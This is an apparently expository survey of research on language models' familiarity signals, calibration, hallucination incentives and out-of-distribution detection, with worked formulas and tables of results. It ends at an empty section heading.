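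The prompt asked, in Polish, who or what each one was. Brzezinka measured the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any answer. One measure was how concentrated the activations in a layer were. It first squares each activation and divides by the total of the squares, which gives a set of shares pᵢ, and then adds up the squares of the shares:

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, and 1/IPR is the effective number of active units. Activations of (2, 0, 0, 0) have an IPR of 1, or one effective unit, while (1, 1, 1, 1) has an IPR of ¼, or four effective units. Computing the IPR requires no training on labelled examples, unlike the linear probes that Brzezinka also tried.

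At every model size and in every domain, the better of IPR and a similar entropy measure separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The probes reached 0.99 to 1.00. These scores are from the best of dozens of layers, a choice that inflates them, so Brzezinka repeated the selection with shuffled labels. The upper end of the shuffled-label scores was about 0.70 to 0.74, well below the scores with the real labels.

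Invented names might differ from real ones in some way other than familiarity. The measure separated famous athletes from obscure ones, all of whom have real names, at 0.97 or better. It also separated obscure athletes from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, though these should have been hard to tell apart if it reflected only familiarity. The models may have learned a little about the obscure athletes, or the invented names may look subtly odd. The comparison of famous and obscure athletes is therefore the cleaner test of familiarity.

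Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model grade them. The table counts the athletes for whom all five answers passed. Under the lenient standard, an answer could leave things out or be cut off by the length limit and still pass, but an invented major achievement counted as an error.

| Bielik model | Famous against invented athletes, better of the two measures (AUROC) | Fully correct, strict standard | Fully correct, lenient standard |
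|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Familiarity was easy to detect even in the smallest model, which almost never gave five correct answers. Small models mostly failed by adding false achievements to a correct identity, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

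Within the famous group, the activations did not reliably predict which athletes a model would describe correctly. In the smallest model, a probe scored 0.58, lower than its score on shuffled labels. In the largest, a probe scored 0.93 but the concentration measures reached only 0.68, and Brzezinka considers even the 0.93 only suggestive because there were just 42 athletes. Ferrando and colleagues had looked for latents that predict errors directly. The best was active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain facts, and distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

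The Bielik models also almost never used the signal to decline or hedge. Of their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. A chat model that hasn't learned to decline can have a nearly perfect recognition signal that does nothing to stop it from making up a biography.

### A follow-up across model families

Famous and invented entities are easy to tell apart, and comparing them shows little about whether the signal comes in degrees. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, therefore collected 1,200 real Polish entities, spread evenly over ten bands of popularity by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. The study used twelve models from four families: Bielik, PLLuM, Gemma-4 and Qwen3. PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text, while Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual.

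Probes separated real from invented names in all four model families, but their scores correlated with the names' popularity much more strongly in some families than in others. Brzezinka measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.57 for the largest Bielik model, 0.28 for the largest PLLuM model, 0.11 for the largest Qwen3 model and 0.09 for the largest Gemma-4 model.

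The PLLuM models were made by training existing models further on Polish text, so they can be compared with the originals. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 for PLLuM-12B and from 0.19 to 0.36 for PLLuM-8B. Architecture, tokenizer and size stayed the same, so exposure to Polish text is the likely cause. A signal that tracked fame in Poland by some other means, such as the style of a name, shouldn't have changed so much.

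Only Gemma-4 tended to decline questions, so Brzezinka used its 12-billion-weight version to test whether the signal can control refusals. The steering direction was the average state for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Steering one way along it raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way lowered refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal in Polish and mostly turned the output into nonsense.

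The additions were much smaller than in the Gemma 2 experiments. From the scaling formula, the addition that made the model refuse every question was about 39% of the state's norm, and the one that eliminated refusals was about 13%. This partly addresses the worry about unnatural states. However, Brzezinka applied the addition at every position while the model wrote its answer, whereas Ferrando and colleagues changed the state only at the end of the name and at the few tokens that close the instruction. Brzezinka also notes that the experiment doesn't show that the model's own familiarity signal, computed as it reads the prompt, normally determines whether it refuses.

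Something besides familiarity also affects whether Gemma-4 declines to answer. In the larger set of names, it declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people but 3% of questions about cities. That looks more like a policy of caution about biographies than a response to how much information the model has stored.

### Frequency or knowledge

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models might have "self-knowledge", by which they mean internal representations of their own capabilities. They add that this awareness doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge and may be specific to recalling facts. A more modest explanation is that the signal tracks how often a name occurred in training, and predicts correct answers only because models know more about frequent names.

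These tests don't show whether the signal reflects how often the model has seen an entity or whether it knows facts about it. The model has presumably seen the title "Turquoise Submarine" rarely or never, and it has no facts about it. The same goes for songs released after training ended. Labelling entities by the model's answers guarantees that the two groups differ in what the model knows about them, but they almost certainly also differ in how often they appeared in training.

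Language models carry information about how often terms appeared in their training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, so the terms can be counted. It measured how well a linear map could turn the model's representation of a subject, such as John Lennon, into its representation of a related object, such as the Beatles. These measurements helped predict how often the terms occurred, adding information that the model's output probabilities did not provide. The prediction method also transferred to a second model without using any of that model's counts.

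Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the alternative more directly by dividing wrong answers into those "associated" with the person's name and those "unassociated" with it. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago makes an associated error, because it is using a link it learned from the two names often occurring together. The error is unassociated if a model that has never come across Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland, which has nothing to do with her name. To sort the errors, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

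They then tried to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

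Page views, in the last row, use no information from inside the model, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. Much of the apparent success of such probes could therefore come from popularity. All the signals do far worse on associated errors, partly because the sorting rule selects errors that depend on the name as heavily as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues also disturbed the model's states at the name and at the last token, and those states too mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers.

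Associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, are concentrated among popular subjects, the people and places that users probably ask about most. In the lowest third of the popularity scale, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the highest third, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

Training a model to decline questions has the same problem. After training on questions that had led to unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors.

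These results are strong evidence against reading the signal as a judgement that the coming answer is true, but they are less decisive about whether it reflects frequency or stored knowledge. Brzezinka found that familiarity scores still helped to predict errors after controlling for page views and domain, both in the largest Bielik model (p = 0.013) and in the largest Qwen3 model (p < 0.001). The remaining predictive power could still come from frequency, because page views are an imperfect measure of exposure. They measure the interest of Wikipedia's readers, and a model's training data may mention a medieval poet far more often than his page views suggest.

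The Qwen3 result also depends on very few successes, because the model gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real entities. The same paper's claim that a familiarity probe is better than popularity at deciding which questions Bielik should answer is hard to believe. It reports the scores as 0.662 against 0.606 on a measure where lower is better, so in the order given, popularity did better.

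A cleaner experiment would control the training data. Researchers could invent names, put some of them in thousands of lists that contain no other information about them, and give each of the others a full biography that appears only a few times. The signal should be stronger for the listed names if it tracks frequency, and stronger for the names with biographies if it tracks knowledge. The experiment would also have to control when each name last appeared, because recency could affect the same directions.

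For now, "self-knowledge" is defensible only in a weak sense. The signal depends on what the network learned in training, so it carries information about the network as well as the name. In some chat models it also affects behaviour, and slightly changes the model's answer when it is asked directly whether it knows a name. But the signal mostly concerns the name, and users nearly always ask about something more specific. The smallest Bielik model could distinguish Lewandowski from an invented athlete almost perfectly, but this did not help it work out which championships he had won.

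## Confidence and calibration

Besides any familiarity signal, a network produces a probability for each particular answer. This probability is often a decent guide to whether the answer is right, but a high one doesn't necessarily mean that the network recognises the input, nor a low one that it has never encountered anything similar. A network can pass the standard test of its confidence without distinguishing between any two inputs.

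### Softmax confidence and calibration error

A classifier's final layer computes one score, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where z_k is the logit of label k and the sum runs over all labels. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax confidence is the largest of these, 0.67 for "cat". A language model applies the same function to one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so even a picture of a teapot would get some division between cat, dog and fox.

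Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how well confidence matches accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted a network's answers into bins of similar confidence, and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, acc_m is the share that are right and conf_m is the average confidence.

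Suppose a network answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 0.6, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the network's confidence is off by eight percentage points on average. The network is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and these gaps would partly cancel if the error didn't use absolute values.

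### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were often badly overconfident. A 110-layer network trained to sort small photographs into 100 categories had a calibration error of 16.5%. An older five-layer design was less accurate, but its calibration error was 4.9%.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" argues that once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's probabilities got worse late in training, which raised the loss on test images, even though the share of test images it labelled wrongly fell from 29% to 27%.

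Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. "Cat" still has the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't change. The researcher chooses T to minimise the loss on examples that the network did not train on. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

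Temperature scaling works best when a network's confidence is consistently too high or consistently too low. In the example with 100 questions, if each question has two possible answers, a temperature of about 1.6 would lower 0.9 to the correct 0.8. It would also lower 0.6 to 0.56, although 65% of those answers are right, but the overall calibration error would still fall from 0.08 to about 0.035. More flexible corrections could fix both groups, but they can overfit when there are hundreds of categories. The most flexible one that Guo and colleagues tried raised the 110-layer network's calibration error to 25%.

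Temperature scaling does not change the weights, so the 110-layer network went from badly to well calibrated without learning anything about any image. This is reason enough to doubt that good calibration shows that a network recognises an input.

### A forecaster that recognises nothing

The network in the example got 74 of its 100 answers right. A forecaster that gives every answer a confidence of 0.74 has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar observation about text in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that gives every possible string the same probability has no knowledge of the language, yet its miscalibration on their measure is zero.

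The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and the ability to tell answers apart. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits exactly:

Brier = Σ (n_m / n)(conf_m − acc_m)² − Σ (n_m / n)(acc_m − a)² + a(1 − a),

where a is the overall share of right answers. The sum containing conf_m is the calibration term. The sum that the formula subtracts is the resolution, which is large when some bins are much more accurate than others. The remaining term, a(1 − a), depends only on the overall accuracy, and is 0.192 here.

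The table applies the split to the same 100 answers with different confidences attached.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUROC | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.194 |
| Corrected to 0.8 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| Always 0.74 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 |
| 0.51 if right, 0.49 if wrong | 0.49 | 1 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.240 |
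| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.192 | 0 |

The forecaster that always gives 0.74 has a slightly better Brier score than the original network, even though the network's confidence partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The forecaster that gives only 0.51 or 0.49 separates them perfectly but has a very high calibration error.

Only resolution requires a network to treat inputs differently, so it is the part that could reflect recognition. But it might reflect something cruder, since a network could get good resolution by giving high confidence to short sums and low confidence to questions about medieval bishops, without having seen any of those questions before.

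### Neurons that adjust confidence

Temperature scaling happens outside the network. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that some language models have learned to do something similar internally, and to vary it from token to token.

After a language model's last layer, a normalisation step rescales the internal state, and a matrix called the unembedding turns the result into logits. Suppose the state has two activations and the unembedding uses only the first. If, for simplicity, the normalisation divides the state by its length, the state (3, 0) has length 3 and becomes (1, 0). If a neuron now adds 4 to the second activation, the state is (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The first activation after normalisation is now 0.6 instead of 1, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. This has the same effect as a temperature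 of 1.67: the order of the tokens stays the same, and their probabilities move closer together.

Stolfo and colleagues call neurons that work this way entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has an equal share. GPT-2 Small's states have 768 activations. Roughly a dozen directions in these states have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions.

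To test whether entropy neurons act through the normalisation's scale, the researchers fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the loss, then repeated this with the scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the neuron's effect. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion weights.

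Another group, the token-frequency neurons, changes the logits directly, moving the model's output towards or away from how often each token occurs in text generally. When a model has little information about the next token, it is sensible to predict roughly these frequencies, with a high probability for "the" and a low one for a rare word fragment. The output of Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data, was closer to these frequencies when the model was less confident. One token-frequency neuron moved the output closer to them by suppressing common tokens, because the model tended to predict those tokens too often.

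These neurons affect the model's confidence in the next token, which need not depend on anything it remembers from training. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. On the second copy, the model could predict most tokens by looking back at the first, and its confidence rose. One entropy neuron counteracted this rise. When they stopped its activation from rising above its average on the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activity also dropped when they disabled the attention heads that detect repetition. It seems to act as a hedge that slightly increases the loss when the model is right and avoids a large loss when it is confidently wrong. The model's confidence came from the repetition in the prompt, so it isn't evidence that the passage was in the training data.

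### P(True) and P(IK)

Token probabilities are hard to interpret when an answer can take many forms. A model asked for the first US president might split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington" without being uncertain about who it was. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) looked for other ways to measure confidence in Anthropic's models of the time, which had 800 million to 52 billion weights.

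Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the answer is a single token. These questions only required the models to compare the options with each other. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model was biased against choosing it.

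The model then judged its own answers. After it answered a question, a second prompt presented the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration. For short answers, showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped. The answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers in general.

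Models of every size were better at judging answers that came from smaller models, probably because a model's own mistakes are answers to which it assigned enough probability to write them.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's predicted probability that it will answer a question correctly, based on the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model for this prediction and trained it together with the rest of the weights. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were right, the training target was two thirds. The table gives the results for the largest model. The four training tasks were trivia, arithmetic, story endings and Python functions, so the maths word problems were new to both versions.

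| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

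Arithmetic is a case where discrimination was better than on trivia but calibration was worse. On arithmetic questions, P(IK) trained only on trivia separated those the model could answer from the rest better than it did on trivia, yet its Brier score was worse. On the story passages, P(IK) was low for nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

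P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what this particular model has learned. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. On the questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but the differences are small, at about 0.06, and I'd guess that most of the score reflects general difficulty.

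P(IK) also depends on the prompt as well as the weights. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. This rise is correct if P(IK) is meant to predict whether the model can answer, but it means that a high P(IK) doesn't show that the model learned the fact in training.

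### Calibration of meanings

P(IK) requires extra training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a measure of confidence that can be computed for any language model without it. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" went together. The semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, it is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7, the largest group is right 70% of the time, and likewise for other values.

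In more than 650 evaluations of four model families, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size.

No one trained these models to be calibrated about meanings, so the result needs explaining. Suppose that, on a set of questions, a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.7, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If the loss depends only on whether the answer has that meaning, it averages −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

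The rest of the explanation is more conjectural. It assumes that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn, and this adjustment is easy only if the model can predict how its answers would be distributed before it starts writing one. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict that distribution for maths problems. The models whose add-ons predicted it well were also better calibrated.

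The theory predicts that calibration should suffer when a model works through a problem step by step, because the model can't predict the result in advance. This happened on the maths problems, where base models became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples gave a different answer. Low confidence there did not mean that the model couldn't solve the problem.

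Further training can also damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model with 7 billion weights. The base version was well calibrated, and a version fine-tuned on example answers was more or less well calibrated too. A version with additional training on pairs of answers, one marked as better, was clearly worse. Unlike the losses used for predicting text and imitating examples, the loss used for these preference pairs doesn't penalise wrong probabilities. Many of the other chat models they tested were also miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

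Some of this damage is superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't undo. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

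### Guessing and the incentives behind it

Suppose a base model spreads its 50 answers about Joren Palvette's birthplace over 30 cities. Its low semantic confidence would be appropriate, but every answer would still name a city. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models that predict text well can be expected to make up facts even under ideal conditions. For example, a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated. If it picks a date at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

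Kalai and colleagues extend this argument. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect a base model's rate of false answers to be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid errors, but it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, which is what base models learn to do.

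Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than declining earns. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability p of being right would earn an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so guessing would score better than declining only when p was above 50%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several of the most widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, as giving no credit for expressing uncertainty.

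Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each answer looks confident on its own, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

This helps to explain how a model can contain a good recognition signal and still invent biographies. If the scoring never rewards declining, training does little to connect the signal to a refusal. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-4 both decline questions about people they don't recognise, even though their developers faced much the same benchmarks.

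Another possible remedy is to reward calibration directly. The model gives a confidence q with each answer, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q = p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. It also still pays to choose the answer most likely to be right.

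The average reward is the accuracy minus the Brier score. A model that gets 74 of 100 answers right and always gives a confidence of 0.74 would get an average reward of 0.548, compared with 0.74 if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. A model could therefore get most of the available reward by learning how often it is right on the training questions, and that rate might be wrong for other kinds of questions. To find out whether such training improves recognition, one should measure resolution, preferably on new topics, as well as calibration error.

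### A fair coin and an unknown capital

A network that predicts a fair coin should give heads a probability of 0.5. A network that knows nothing about Astana and Almaty except that they are Kazakhstan's two largest cities should also give each a probability of 0.5 when asked which is the capital. The confidence is the same, even though the coin is a much more familiar subject. Further training would not improve the prediction for the coin, but a single sentence naming the capital could teach the network the answer to the other question.

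Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from the world, as with the coin, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty includes ambiguity in the question. For example, a model asked to name a city in France may give every candidate a low probability because so many answers are right.

High confidence is also an unreliable sign of familiarity. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number (the product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, whether or not it has learned what a composite number is. A model can also be confident because a wrong answer is familiar, as with the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied.

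Ensembles are one way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Researchers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and compare the entropy of their average prediction with the average entropy of their individual predictions:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H(individual prediction),

where H is the entropy, here in bits. Take an ensemble of two. For the coin, both networks predict 50:50, so both entropies are 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. For the capital, one network may be certain of Astana and the other of Almaty. Their average is 50:50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

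This works only if missing knowledge makes the networks disagree. If both have learned to give each city a probability of 0.5 when they lack the answer, their disagreement is 0 and doesn't distinguish the capital from the coin. Well-calibrated language models could easily behave this way, since each already spreads its probability over the plausible answers.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes a method that needs only one network. In training, the network learns to predict two independent answers to each question, both from a source it is supposed to imitate. It can see one answer while predicting the other, which the paper calls cheating. This helps a great deal if the question asks for a capital the network doesn't know, because two experts will name the same city, but it doesn't help with two coin tosses, because the result of one doesn't affect the other. After training, one can give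 the network its own guess as if it were an expert's answer and measure how much its next prediction changes. A larger change means that the network knew less.

The underlying mathematics is simple. Consider a group of questions that the network can't tell apart, and let r be the probability that an expert gives answer A to one of them. Across the group, a calibrated network gives A a probability equal to the average of r, and gives two A's a probability equal to the average of r². Therefore

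P(A and A) − P(A)² = average of r² − (average of r)² = variance of r.

For fair coins, r is always 0.5, so the difference is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For capitals where the experts all say A in half the cases and all say B in the other half, the difference is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A network that predicts only single answers gives A a probability of 0.5 in both situations, so its predictions can't distinguish them.

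The paper proves that a calibrated model of answer pairs yields confidence intervals for the true probabilities and a reliable test for answers that the experts would never give. Such a model needs data with two independent answers to exactly the same question, which ordinary text seldom contains. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would detect missing knowledge, not unfamiliarity. For example, a model could have trained on thousands of pages about Kazakhstan's oil industry without learning the country's capital.

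### Calibration on shifted data

Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the network. Guo and colleagues' methods assume that the examples used to choose the temperature come from the same distribution as later inputs. After temperature scaling, a network might be right 80% of the time on clear photographs when its confidence is 0.8. In fog, its accuracy might fall to 50% while its confidence falls only to 0.7. The temperature can't correct for this because it was chosen without foggy photographs.

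Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many methods for estimating classifiers' uncertainty on shifted data of this sort. Accuracy and calibration both got worse under shift, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which summarises their results. Even without a shift, some classifiers are severely overconfident and others are well calibrated, as Nakkiran and colleagues note. They attribute the difference to training practice. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise, while developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

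Language models can also be either underconfident or overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on maths word problems, which were new to both versions of their largest model. The version trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the version trained on four tasks was overconfident. Applying the same correction to both would have made one of them less well calibrated.

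Nakkiran and colleagues expect semantic calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, and give TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a likely exception. A model may be confident in a wrong answer to these questions because it has seen that answer so often. The format of the question also seems to matter, since Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers.

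Training penalises a network for bad probabilities only on the inputs in its training data. A new kind of input can still produce a large logit for one label, so the network's confidence doesn't necessarily fall on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers do, however, use low confidence as a simple way to detect them.

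## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input to a classifier. The score should be high for inputs that resemble the training data and low for all others, so that the detector can reject low-scoring inputs and a person can check them. Most of these scores come from a classifier trained only to tell its own categories apart, and researchers disagree about whether such a network can detect inputs unlike its training data.

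### Measuring a detector

Researchers test a detector by mixing new images from the same source as the training data with images from somewhere else, then checking how well the detector's score separates the two. A difference in style is called a covariate shift, and a new category is called a semantic shift. Semantic shifts are harder to detect when the new categories look like the old ones, such as wolves when the training data contains dogs.

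Besides AUROC, most papers report FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. The positives are the familiar inputs, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts. If a threshold accepts 19 of 20 familiar images and 4 of 10 unfamiliar ones, the FPR95 is 40%, compared with 95% for random scores.

A method can do fairly well on one measure and badly on the other. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports a test in which a classifier's confidence separated photographs from random noise with an AUROC of 0.84 but an FPR95 of 99.2%. The noise images scored lower than most photographs, but almost none scored below the threshold, which is set so that 95% of photographs score above it.

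### Four scores

Suppose a classifier has the labels cat, dog and fox. Photograph A shows an animal that looks like both a cat and a dog, and its logits are 10, 9 and 0. Photograph B shows something that faintly resembles a cat, and its logits are 3, 0 and 0.

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability,

MSP(x) = max p_k(x).

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a detection score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), that paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probability is misleading when viewed in isolation, but it can still be useful for ranking, because a detector only needs unfamiliar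 inputs to score lower than familiar ones. The MSP is 0.73 for photograph A and 0.91 for photograph B, so B counts as more familiar, although B's logits are much smaller.

ODIN, the method Liang and colleagues introduced, changes this score in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before the softmax. With N labels and a very high temperature, the largest probability is approximately

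1/N + (z_max − z_mean) / (N T),

where z_max is the largest logit and z_mean the average one. The ranking then depends on how far the largest logit is above the average. That gap is 3.7 for photograph A and 2 for B, so A now counts as more familiar. Temperature scaling for calibration leaves the order of the labels unchanged, but as this example shows, it can change the order of the inputs.

ODIN also alters the image before scoring it:

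x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x; T)),

where S is the largest probability at temperature T and ε is a small number. The gradient ∇ gives the effect of each pixel on the score, and the formula moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises it. Calculating the gradient means working backwards through the network, as in a backward pass, but only the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. Liang and colleagues found that the alteration tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

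The energy score also uses the logits, but skips the division that makes probabilities add up to 1:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k).

Familiar inputs should have low energy E, so detectors usually use −E as the score. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises −E by 100. The energy score therefore keeps information about the overall size of the logits that the softmax probabilities lose.

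| Score (higher means more familiar) | Photograph A: logits 10, 9, 0 | Photograph B: logits 3, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| The same at T = 1,000 | 0.3346 | 0.3340 |
| Negative energy | 10.3 | 3.1 |

Mahalanobis distance uses the features, meaning the activations just before the logits. It requires the average features μ_c of each category c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary and move together within categories. The distance of an input with features h is

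M(x) = min (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where the minimum is over categories. Suppose cats have average features (4, 20), and the two features vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image with features (4, 30) has a distance of 1, since it differs from the average by one standard deviation. An image with features (9, 20) has a distance of 25, although its features are nearer to the average in ordinary terms.

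### From early results to recent ones

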